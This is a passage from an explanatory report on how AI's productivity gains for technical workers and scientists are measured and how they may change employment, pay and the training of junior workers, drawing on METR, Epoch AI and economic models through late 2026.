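| 50% | 5 times | 1.67 times | 2.24 times | 3 times |
| 50% | 10 times | 1.82 times | 3.16 times | 5.5 times |

The gap between the measures grows as AI speeds up one activity more. In the last row, the programmer's work could be 3.2 times as valuable, well above the limit of two that applies when the mix stays fixed, but only if the extra code is a good substitute for other work. If each change needs its own review, or each hypothesis its own experiment, the column for old tasks is more accurate.

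The inequalities also depend on people knowing how much time AI saves them on each task. METR warns that the inequalities can fail if people divide their time according to mistaken beliefs about these savings, as the programmers in its first trial may have done.

The gap between time saved and value gained is widest for work that nobody would have done without AI, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Each app took minutes instead of months, but he had built almost none before, so they can't have been worth months of his time. *Formal Uplift* shows that the time saved on such tasks can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor.

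A small amount of work that AI greatly speeds up can inflate the speed gain for a whole week. In one of METR's examples, an academic spends a tenth of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and the rest of the week working at the usual speed. Without AI, the same work would have taken 3.9 weeks (0.9 + 0.1 × 30). The academic can truthfully report working almost four times as fast, even if the website has little value.

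The same problem affects estimates for whole economies. Anthropic's researchers estimated from Claude conversations that AI cut the time for a typical request by 80 per cent. They combined this with the finding that people regularly used Claude for tasks accounting for about 11 per cent of wages to estimate a productivity gain of roughly 17 per cent. METR objects that the task categories are broad. A translator may use Claude only for the passages it translates best and do the rest by hand, in which case the whole job speeds up by less than the fivefold gain on the requests.

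### What technical workers report

For its May 2026 survey, METR questioned 349 technical workers between February and April, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent thought AI made their tasks three times as fast, but the median estimates of the gain in value were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times across three differently worded questions.

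METR asked, for instance, how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace that person. Two of the value questions should have had roughly the same answers but did not, which suggests that people found value hard to estimate. METR had expected a larger difference between speed and value.

If coding takes half of a worker's day and becomes five times as fast, the worker would do the new tasks three times as fast and produce about 2.2 times as much value, as in the table. The median gains in speed and value are therefore compatible, but both could still be inaccurate.

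Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that programmers in METR's first trial believed they had at about that time, although the trial measured a slowdown. Most survey respondents did different work from those programmers, so their gains may be real, but the steady rise in reported gains could partly reflect growing enthusiasm.

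METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group it examined. Knowing about the trial may have made their estimates more realistic, or they may have given the trial too much weight. Their work may also have offered fewer chances to benefit from AI. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

The sample is another weakness. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded. The response rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. People with strong views on AI may have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire. METR paid about 70 per cent of the participants an average of $200 each, which may have attracted some with no particular interest in AI.

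METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the claims of two more because their descriptions didn't match what it knew of agents' abilities. Another person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the other two. These were the most extreme answers, so they don't show how much the typical respondent exaggerated.

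The median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, but METR considers this weak evidence of a large gain. A language model had estimated the salaries, and some people offered more than their entire pay. Employees also don't receive all the value of their work, so they could be willing to pay much less for AI than it is worth to their employer.

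### Estimating gains from transcripts and code

Researchers can estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI instead of asking people how much faster it made them. METR used a language model to do this for its own staff's Claude Code sessions, which produced the speed gains of 1.5 to 13 times mentioned earlier. When METR checked the model's estimates against 34 made by people, they were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually too high. Several staff members also estimated their own time savings, and every answer was below the figure calculated from their transcripts.

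Counting work that would not have happened without AI also inflates the measured speed gain. In a sample of eight pull requests by one staff member, such work made up about 47 per cent of the estimated time to do everything by hand. If that work were worthless, a measured speed gain of 10 times would shrink to 5.3 times. It was presumably worth something, so the right correction is smaller.

METR estimated the time people spent with Claude by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. This method can miss much of the time people spend checking the agent's work, because someone who reads its code for half an hour without typing a message adds almost nothing to the total.

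The staff member with the highest speed gain ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may make staff more productive, or it may just mean that they get more low-value tasks done. The analysis can't distinguish between these explanations.

Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged pull request without AI. Epoch AI then added up the estimates for each day that any of 41 core contributors worked.

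| Quarter | Days worked | Days with at least 12 hours of unaided work | Days with at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

An engineer couldn't do more than 24 hours' work in a day by hand, so the last column looks like direct evidence of a speed gain. The starting figure for the year's rise from 2 to 8 per cent is unreliable, because it represents only two days out of 101. The increase since late 2025 is clearer.

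Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. On the typical pull request, the highest of the models' three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Some of the extreme days may come from counting all the hours spent on a change towards the day it was saved to the project, so a week's work saved only on Friday would count towards Friday.

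### What eight times as much code means for research

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what this implied for research. His central assumptions were that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helped with nothing else, and that the new code was as useful per line as the old. He used a standard economic model of output, in which

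gain in research output = *M*^*β*

where *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of time spent coding before AI. With *M* at 8 and *β* at 0.5, each researcher's output rises 2.83 times.

Kwa then varied how easily code could substitute for other research work, such as thinking and planning, and found that the gain in research output stayed close to 2.8 times. If the two are hard to substitute, extra code soon loses its value, so researchers spend less time coding. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding at least 23 times as fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If the two are easy to substitute, researchers move nearly all their time into coding, and a speed-up of about four times is enough to explain the eightfold increase.

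The calculation fails if research requires code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, even if code took no time to write, a researcher's output and the amount of code worth writing would at most double, so an eightfold increase in code would be pointless. Either more code can help without a proportional increase in other work, or much of the new code adds nothing to research. Kwa prefers the first explanation because he assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. A sceptic can accept the mathematics but prefer the second, and conclude that people are writing code because it has become easy and enjoyable.

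The same eightfold increase therefore fits very different gains in research output:

| Assumption about the code | Gain in each researcher's output |
|---|---|
| As useful as before; coding took 50% of the time | 2.8 times |
| As useful as before; coding took 30% of the time | 1.9 times |
| AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code | 2.3–2.7 times |
| The same, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8–2.1 times |
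| AI uses 1.5 times as many lines, and half of what remains is worthless | 1.6 times |

The 1.83 is Kwa's rough estimate from METR's first trial, where the data were compatible with anything from 1.22 to 2.57. The 30 per cent row and the last row use his basic formula with other assumptions. Kwa thinks a gain below two times is unlikely and puts his central estimate at about 2.5, but says others at METR disagree. AI may also help with work other than coding, which would raise all the figures.

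Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. This is consistent with Kwa's estimate, because AI research needs computing power as well as people. He cites a formula in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If researchers become 2.83 times as productive and computing power stays the same, progress becomes only 1.77 times as fast.

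Newer evidence concerns how fast the models improve rather than the code. A METR team studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

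AI assistance would then have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, close to the figure implied by Kwa's calculation. The agreement may be a coincidence, because METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Still, the assessment is a reason not to assume that the slow parts of a job will always cancel out a large speed gain. Researchers at Anthropic can test many of their ideas on computers, without waiting for a laboratory or a patient.

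### More hypotheses than scientists can test

Many scientists still have to wait to test their ideas. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data.

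A longer list of hypotheses can still be valuable if scientists know which ones to test. Suppose a laboratory produces ten hypotheses a month, tests them all and finds one that is right. With AI, it produces 30, of which three are right, but it can still test only ten. If it picks them at random, it will still make one discovery a month on average, and its backlog will grow by 20. If its scientists could always pick out the right ones, it would make three.

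AI may also produce worse hypotheses than scientists do, which would make the backlog less valuable than it seems. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the researchers had not measured quality, though he suspected many of the ideas deserved attention. About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. These are more likely to produce results, but the results may matter less.

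In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes letting Claude look for questions that suited its abilities. It found uses for his exact methods of calculation in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often correct but scientifically unremarkable at first, and he brought in experts from those fields to steer the work towards questions that mattered to them.

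The survey probably overstates the average scientist's gain. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The scientists also estimated their own savings, and many of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) uses 207,000 research sessions with Claude to estimate how much AI could speed up each field. The main figures here come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026). If scientists made full use of current AI, it could take over between 27 and 52 per cent of the hours they put into a new study, with a median of 38 per cent. Removing 38 per cent of the hours would make research about 1.6 times as fast by the bottleneck formula, and removing 52 per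 cent would make it about 2.1 times as fast. The study's own estimates are 2.02 times for statistics and 1.96 for computer science. Laboratory work limits the gain in biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

These are scenarios, and scientists may not use AI where it would help most. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that scientists use Claude mainly for tasks it already does well, rather than for the problems they consider hardest.

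### When checking becomes the scarce step

In a team, the step that AI leaves unchanged is often checking the work. For example, a software team might have three programmers who write code and a senior colleague who reviews it. Each change takes six hours to write and two to review, so in an eight-hour day the programmers write four changes and the reviewer checks all four. If AI makes writing four times as fast, the programmers write 16 changes a day, but the reviewer can still check only four. The other 12 join the queue each day, and the team delivers no more than before.

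If all four people could review each other's code, they could finish about nine changes a day, since each change would take 3.5 hours in total. With a single reviewer, an AI tool that halved the reviewing time without letting more faults through would double the team's output, while a faster coding agent would add nothing. The reviewer could also read less carefully, which would clear the queue but let through more of the costly errors described earlier.

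Code records from 2026 suggest that reviewers have much more to read. In Epoch AI's data, the number of days on which a core Codex contributor produced work that would have taken at least 12 hours unaided rose from about 30 in the third quarter of 2025 to about 212 in the second quarter of 2026. Merged pull requests at Microsoft also rose, by 24 per cent. Counts of merged code can't show how long changes waited for review, or whether a person or another AI reviewed them. Epoch AI told its models to ignore review delays, so its estimates exclude them, though they may have grown along with the code. Kwa suggests that if coding becomes fast enough, researchers may no longer have time to read any of the code.

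Codreanu told Hall that 89 per cent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved each week don't already allow for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checking gains just over five.

The time and money needed to check a result vary by field. A mathematician can have a computer check a proof, but a biologist may have to make a protein and test it in living cells. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that fields will therefore speed up at different rates, depending on how far they can remove such bottlenecks. It suggests that experts with practical laboratory knowledge can help in the meantime by rejecting poor proposals before anyone spends money on testing them.

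Some of the checking calls for expertise. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, asking the model to clarify, check or revise its answer. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise. This may be because the model gave worse answers to the hardest requests, but the follow-ups still took the scientists' time.

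## How higher expert productivity can raise or lower the demand for workers

If each expert gets more done with AI, an employer can serve the same customers with fewer experts, or it can cut its prices, win more business and hire. Which happens depends largely on how much more work customers buy when prices fall.

### Whether cheaper work creates enough extra demand

Economists measure this response with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose AI multiplies output per worker by *a*, and the price falls in step to 1/*a* of what it was. If the elasticity is *ε*, customers buy *a*^*ε* times as much. Each worker now produces *a* times as much, so employment changes by a factor of

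*a*^*ε* / *a* = *a*^(*ε* − 1)

If workers become 1.5 times as productive and the elasticity is 0.5, customers buy about 22 per cent more, but employment falls by about 18 per cent. If the elasticity is 1.5, customers buy 84 per cent more and employment rises by about 22 per cent. At an elasticity of exactly 1, employment stays the same.

An elasticity above 1 produces the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people had found many new uses for cheap steam power. Fortune (2026) sets out the same argument for lawyers, in which AI makes legal services cheaper, so more people use them and the country needs more lawyers. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo calls this the "Jevons employment effect". However, employment falls if demand grows by less than productivity. If lawyers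 became ten times as productive and the elasticity were 0.5, people would buy more than three times as much legal work from 68 per cent fewer lawyers.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, contrast software with food. Machines cut employment in farming because people can eat only so much. The amount of software has grown a millionfold, and the number of American programmers has risen from almost none in 1950 to millions. In the talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan adds that employment has grown among radiologists and held steady among translators, although AI has been good at translation for nearly a decade. These examples show that better tools needn't shrink an occupation. They don't measure how strongly demand responds to higher productivity, because demand for software also grew as people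 bought computers and phones, and demand for scans grows as populations age.

The formula also assumes that wages are the only cost and that customers receive the whole saving. If wages make up half the cost of a service and workers become 1.5 times as productive, the price falls by only a sixth. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 31 per cent more and employment falls by 12 per cent. The elasticity would have to exceed 2.2 for employment to rise. A firm with little competition might keep part of the saving as profit, so demand would rise even less.

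The productivity figure also has to measure what customers receive. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 per cent more software releases. In the formula, *a* is therefore much closer to 1.3 than to 8.

AI can also reduce demand for a product directly, an effect the formula leaves out. Chegg, a company that sold homework help, laid off staff after students turned to chatbots, and the layoffs had little to do with how productive its workers were.

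### Different effects on seniors and juniors

The formula treats all workers in an occupation as interchangeable. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas argues that AI affects them differently according to what they know. He reasons that if AI can reproduce codified knowledge but not tacit knowledge, it will replace people who rely on what they learned from textbooks, as entry-level workers mostly do, and help those who rely on experience.

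A hypothetical consulting firm employs 10 seniors at $100,000 a year and 20 juniors at $50,000, and completes 100 projects a year. Each project costs $10,000 in senior pay and $10,000 in junior pay. AI then does 60 per cent of the juniors' work, and none of the seniors', at negligible cost. The cost of a project falls by 30 per cent, to $14,000, and the firm cuts its price to match.

| | Before AI | With AI, elasticity 0.5 | With AI, elasticity 1.5 |
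|---|---|---|---|
| Projects a year | 100 | 120 | 171 |
| Senior jobs | 10 | 12.0 | 17.1 |
| Junior jobs | 20 | 9.6 | 13.7 |
| All jobs | 30 | 21.5 | 30.7 |

The firm needs more seniors and fewer juniors in both cases. With the higher elasticity, total employment barely changes, so a count of all consultants would not show the loss of a third of the junior jobs. Junior employment would rise only if demand grew by more than 150 per cent, because AI does 60 per cent of juniors' work.

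Experienced people take years to train, so firms competing for them would probably drive up their pay before the number of experienced workers could grow by 71 per cent. According to Fortune (2026), Davis found that experience has become more valuable in occupations exposed to AI. Payroll data from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) show a similar split in employment between young and experienced workers.

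### Whether AI removes the expert or the inexpert tasks

The consultants in the example kept the expert part of their work, but in other jobs that part may be the easiest for AI to take over. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that whether AI takes over the expert part of a job determines what happens to pay and employment.

In their model, everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't, and each person can do tasks up to their own level of expertise but not harder ones. If a machine takes over the hardest tasks, less expert people can enter the occupation, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. MIT Sloan reports that Thompson gives taxi drivers as an example of the first effect. They once needed to know a city's streets,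 but satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary, which lowered pay and brought in many more drivers.

Computers had opposite effects on two kinds of clerk whose work had looked equally routine:

| | Accounting clerks and bookkeepers | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks computers took over | Basic bookkeeping | Computing prices, checking stock records |
| Tasks that remained | Solving problems that need specialist knowledge | Counting, weighing and shelving stock |
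| US employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| US employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Typical hourly pay after inflation, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Typical hourly pay after inflation, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared or been added, and judged how expert each task was by how rare and specialised the words describing it were. The number of tasks had a separate effect, and occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink.

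The model behind this explanation assumes that the elasticity of demand is above 1, so that higher productivity by itself never reduces employment. But Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may have lost jobs simply because computers let fewer of them do all the bookkeeping anyone wanted. Their data also end before generative AI.

If the argument carries over to AI, a tool that narrows the gap between novices and experienced workers may hurt the experienced workers' pay, even when it raises everyone's output. In the customer-support study, the assistant diagnosed technical faults, which had been the expert part of the job. More people could then do the job well, so experienced agents would have less bargaining power. By contrast, a coding agent that writes routine functions for a senior engineer takes over the less expert part of the work, which should make the engineer's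 remaining skills more valuable.

### Why good checkers may become scarce

One expert task that AI creates is checking its own output. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, present a model in which the supply of capable checkers limits how much useful work AI can do. In its simplest form, each task has two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power

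cost to check = checker's pay × time until mistakes show / checker's experience

A mistake in a program may show up within milliseconds, while a bad investment may not become apparent for years. The person who checks the work is responsible for the result all that time, so a long wait makes checking a heavy burden even if reading the work takes an hour. Experience reduces this burden because an expert can often foresee a failure.

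A firm uses AI if that costs less than a worker's wage, and pays for a check if that costs less than its checking budget. This gives four kinds of task:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | AI does the work and people check it | AI does the work without a proper check |
| **Expensive to automate** | People do the work, and others can check it | People do the work, relying on tacit knowledge |

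As computing power grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Whether an expert checks the AI's work depends partly on who pays for mistakes. Suppose 5 per cent of AI-written reports contain a serious error that causes a $50,000 loss, and an expert would catch 80 per cent of these errors. Ignoring the cost of repairs, checking prevents an average loss of $2,000 per report. A firm that bears the whole loss will pay an expert $400 for a check, but a firm that bears only a tenth of it will not, because the check would save it only $200.

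Catalini and colleagues therefore expect expert checkers to find well-paid work in fields such as health care, finance and defence, where mistakes are costly to the firm that makes them. In other fields, they expect unchecked work to spread. Even firms that employ experts would have them check only samples of the work, because AI output can grow much faster than the number of experienced people. The best checkers might gather in a few large companies that can afford to insure the results.

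Catalini and colleagues assume several of the steps that lead to this conclusion. In their basic equations, computing power lowers the cost of doing the work but not the cost of checking it. Pay and checking budgets are fixed inputs, so the model doesn't derive the rise in checkers' pay. They only sketch how pay, liability and the allocation of experts would work, and leave the full mathematics to a later version.

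The paper does consider using AI to check AI. In its equations, this makes checking seem easier but lets more faults through, because the two systems share blind spots. How many more faults get through is also an assumption. Different models, or a model combined with ordinary tests, might share far fewer blind spots than copies of one model. Proof-checking software already makes some kinds of checking easy, as the paper recognises. The paper's prediction is most plausible for work where mistakes take years to appear and no mechanical test can find them.

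Even experts who are well paid to check AI output may lose their advantage, because each correction they make can become training data for the next model. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". An expert who refused to share their knowledge would gain little if competitors kept sharing theirs.

### Who trains the next experts

The supply of checkers also depends on training today's juniors. A firm has little reason to pay for general training, because a rival can hire the person as soon as the training is finished. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, by the economist Luis Garicano, explains that firms have got round this by giving juniors work that pays for their training. A law firm, for example, can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer who reviews contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for the junior's training.

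Garicano and Luis Rayo (2025) model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. AI makes the simplest junior work worthless, but it can also make experts more productive, which gives the junior more to learn and the firm more to gain. They compare the two effects with the "expertise leverage ratio", the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.718, training is always at least as profitable as before AI.

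A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces *X* a year, and a junior gives the firm everything they produce during training. The junior can leave at any time and earn what they are already able to produce, so the firm has to hold back enough knowledge to make staying worthwhile. If people discount future income at a rate *r*, the most the junior can know without leaving grows at that same rate. Someone who trains for *T* years therefore starts with an output of *X* × *e*^(−*rT*), and the value of the training to the firm is

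*T* × *X* × *e*^(−*rT*)

This is largest when *T* is 1/*r*, or ten years if *r* is 10 per cent. The junior then starts at *X*/*e*, about 37 per cent of an expert's output. AI that performs below this level doesn't change the arrangement. If AI reaches half of an expert's output, the firm has to bring the junior up to that level at once, and has only the remaining half to teach in exchange for labour. Training then lasts about seven years and earns the firm less. Further advances in AI could eventually make training not worth offering.

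Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes some remedies. Juniors could agree to work for lower pay after training, governments could subsidise apprenticeships, or universities could train students well enough to be immediately more useful than AI alone.

The quality of training could fall even if the number of junior jobs did not. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models an economy in which novices learn tacit knowledge from the one expert they work for. Suppose the best partner in a city trains ten juniors and AI reduces that to six. The other four find jobs with an average partner, who can now afford to expand. Output rises immediately and nobody is unemployed, but those four learn less and later pass on less. The juniors would pay to stay with the best partner, but they have no savings and can't borrow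 against their knowledge, because a bank can't seize it.

This loss isn't inevitable in Ide's model. If AI also saved the best partner enough supervision time to run twice as many cases, with six juniors on each set, they would train 12 people instead of ten. Ide thinks early evidence fits the loss better, but nobody has yet tracked where displaced juniors go and whom they learn from.

Employers could also give juniors different work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) suggests that call-centre recruits could start by supervising and correcting AI, then move up to evaluating quality and designing the AI's conversations. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a more expensive solution, in which firms give juniors the hardest tasks, which AI can't do, and accept worse results while they learn. A firm that did this would pay to train people its rivals could then hire, a problem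 that routine work used to solve.

AI itself may provide the missing practice. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), on the paper by Catalini and colleagues, suggests that using AI to practise could compress years of experience into months. In their model, a person's experience eventually settles at

(hours of routine work + hours of practice) / rate at which experience fades

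If AI takes over 800 hours of a junior's routine work a year, 800 hours of equally realistic practice would fully replace that experience. Better practice might take less time, since a simulator can present rare emergencies in a week that a doctor might otherwise see once a decade. Someone would still have to pay for hours that produce nothing to sell. Catalini and colleagues also point out that if a task can be simulated perfectly, AI can probably learn to do it too.

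The studies described earlier only partly support this optimistic case. Newcomers in customer support improved much faster with AI, and some kept part of the improvement when working without it, but the trial with patent lawyers found no clear gain in juniors' own skill. Neither study shows that practice with AI can replace years of work under a good senior colleague.

### Whether people keep the work of deciding and checking

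A shortage of experts would matter much less if AI could take over their remaining tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that in a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that would move from less skilled to more skilled work. Fortune also says his framing has shifted since. When earlier machines took over one occupation, people could move to another that needed similar abilities. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, by saanyaojha, summarizes Amodei's reasoning that AI is improving at all of these occupations at once, and also at the new ones that would normally replace them.

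If Amodei is right, the Jevons paradox won't protect jobs. A tenfold rise in demand for contracts creates more work for lawyers only if each contract still needs some of a lawyer's time. Once computers can produce contracts without lawyers, they will do the extra work too.

For that to happen, AI would have to decide what to do and check the result as well as people can, including catching mistakes that similar models share. It would have to cost less than the person it replaced. Clients, courts and insurers would have to accept work that no human had approved, and AI would have to take most of the new tasks that cheaper services made possible. Some of the technical conditions are closer to being met. In TasteVal, for instance, a model chose experiments more efficiently than unaided experts. The legal and commercial conditions depend on people's decisions as well as on the models.

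Even if AI could fully replace workers, wages wouldn't necessarily fall to zero. Catalini and colleagues describe a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI can do all the work essential to growth. A person's wage then approaches the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Total wages are no lower than before, but their share of a much larger economy shrinks toward zero. Catalini and colleagues themselves think people would still be needed to check the work.

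Narayanan expects people to keep a large role. He and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has shrunk the building part, but the other two require engineers to understand the customer, the business and the code. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls where the load goes without lifting it.

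In his talk, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of engineers' work before AI. If AI did that third instantly and the rest stayed the same, engineers would be 1.5 times as productive, and employment could fall by 18 per cent or rise by 22 per cent at the elasticities used earlier. But Narayanan thinks the rest of the work may be growing as the coding shrinks. If it took a quarter more time, engineers would be only 1.2 times as productive, because extra checking would use up much of the time that AI saves. Employment would then fall by about 9 per cent or rise by about 10 per cent.

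In some fields, AI may create work for one side by helping the other. When it makes lawsuits easier to file, for example, the people being sued need lawyers to respond. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines*, reports Narayanan's view that this competition can keep increasing the total amount of legal work. That would be good for lawyers' employment, though society might benefit little from the extra lawsuits.

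Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may one day be reliable enough for teams to release important software without fully understanding it. They argue that society could still require a human to be accountable, through professional norms, liability law and regulation. Their prediction therefore differs from Amodei's on what people will permit as well as on what AI will be able to do. Competition could make such rules harder to maintain, because a firm that skipped human checks could charge less. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, a firm would skip them wherever others bore most of the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor regard poorly supervised agents as rare exceptions so far, but they call the lack of data on how common they are a critical gap.

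People kept in charge of checking AI's work wouldn't necessarily have good jobs. Narayanan told Lichtenberg that workers might end up doing "janitorial work", monitoring systems that do most of the intellectual work and taking the blame when the systems fail. Researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A crane operator can see the load and stop the crane, but a reviewer who has two minutes to approve each of 200 AI decisions a day, and no power to slow the system down, is held responsible for decisions they can't control.

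## What employment data show up to late 2026

In the best-known forecast of AI's effect on employment, Dario Amodei told the American news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. He repeated the figure for entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay, and Fortune has since reported that he now frames the issue differently. According to *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), AI has so far displaced fewer workers than Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had predicted.

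The period Amodei gave runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so nobody can yet say that he was wrong. But the two parts of his forecast, the job losses and the rise in unemployment, differ greatly in size. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a count of about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States. If one in five of these is entry-level, losing half of the entry-level jobs would put 3.2 million people out of work. If none of them found another job, unemployment would rise from 4 per cent to about 6. At 10 per cent, about ten million more people would be unemployed than at 4 per cent. Most of that increase would have to come from outside entry-level office work, or from a recession.

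### Unemployment, hiring and layoffs

The US unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the last full week of November, the lowest since 1969 (ABC News, 2026, *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969*). In 1969 the American workforce was less than half its present size.

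| Measure | Latest figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, November | 4.0% | Lowest since January 2025 |
| Change in jobs, November | −6,000 | Average of +58,000 a month over six months |
| New benefit claims, four-week average | 194,000 | Mostly 200,000–240,000 since 2022 |
| Hires, October | 3.4% of jobs | Same as in September |
| Job openings rate, October | 4.6% | 4.0% in December 2025 |

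The four-week average of jobless claims is more reliable than the weekly figure. An economist says in EconoTimes' *U.S. Jobless Claims Fall to 181,000, Lowest Since May 1969* (2026) that adjustments for Thanksgiving may have distorted that week's count.

Unemployment can fall while employers cut jobs if few new people are looking for work. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, Berger (2026) explains that the economy now needs far fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady because the labour supply is growing slowly, partly as a result of immigration policy. An average of 58,000 new jobs a month was enough to lower the rate by 0.27 percentage points in half a year. The labour force grew by 337,000 over the year, according to an experimental series that corrects for a change in population estimates. Published figures show it shrinking by a million, which Berger attributes to the statisticians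 not applying that change to earlier months.

Economists call the present pattern "low hire, low fire". Employers lay off few people but also take on few new ones. A simple model shows why the unemployment rate reveals so little about it. If a share *s* of employed people become unemployed each month, and a share *f* of unemployed people find work, the unemployment rate settles at

*s* / (*s* + *f*)

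If 1 per cent of employed people become unemployed each month (*s*) and 24 per cent of unemployed people find work (*f*), unemployment settles at 4 per cent. If both rates halve, it is still 4 per cent. People with jobs are less likely to lose them, but the average search for work, including for people leaving university, lengthens from about four months to more than eight.

The median unemployed person in November had been looking for work for 12.2 weeks, the longest in five years. Berger doesn't think this shows that people are taking longer to find work, although it looks like what the model predicts. The number of people unemployed for 15 weeks or more barely changed over the year, while the number unemployed for less time fell, which raises the median even if nobody searches for longer. But the recovery has done little for people who had already been searching for months.

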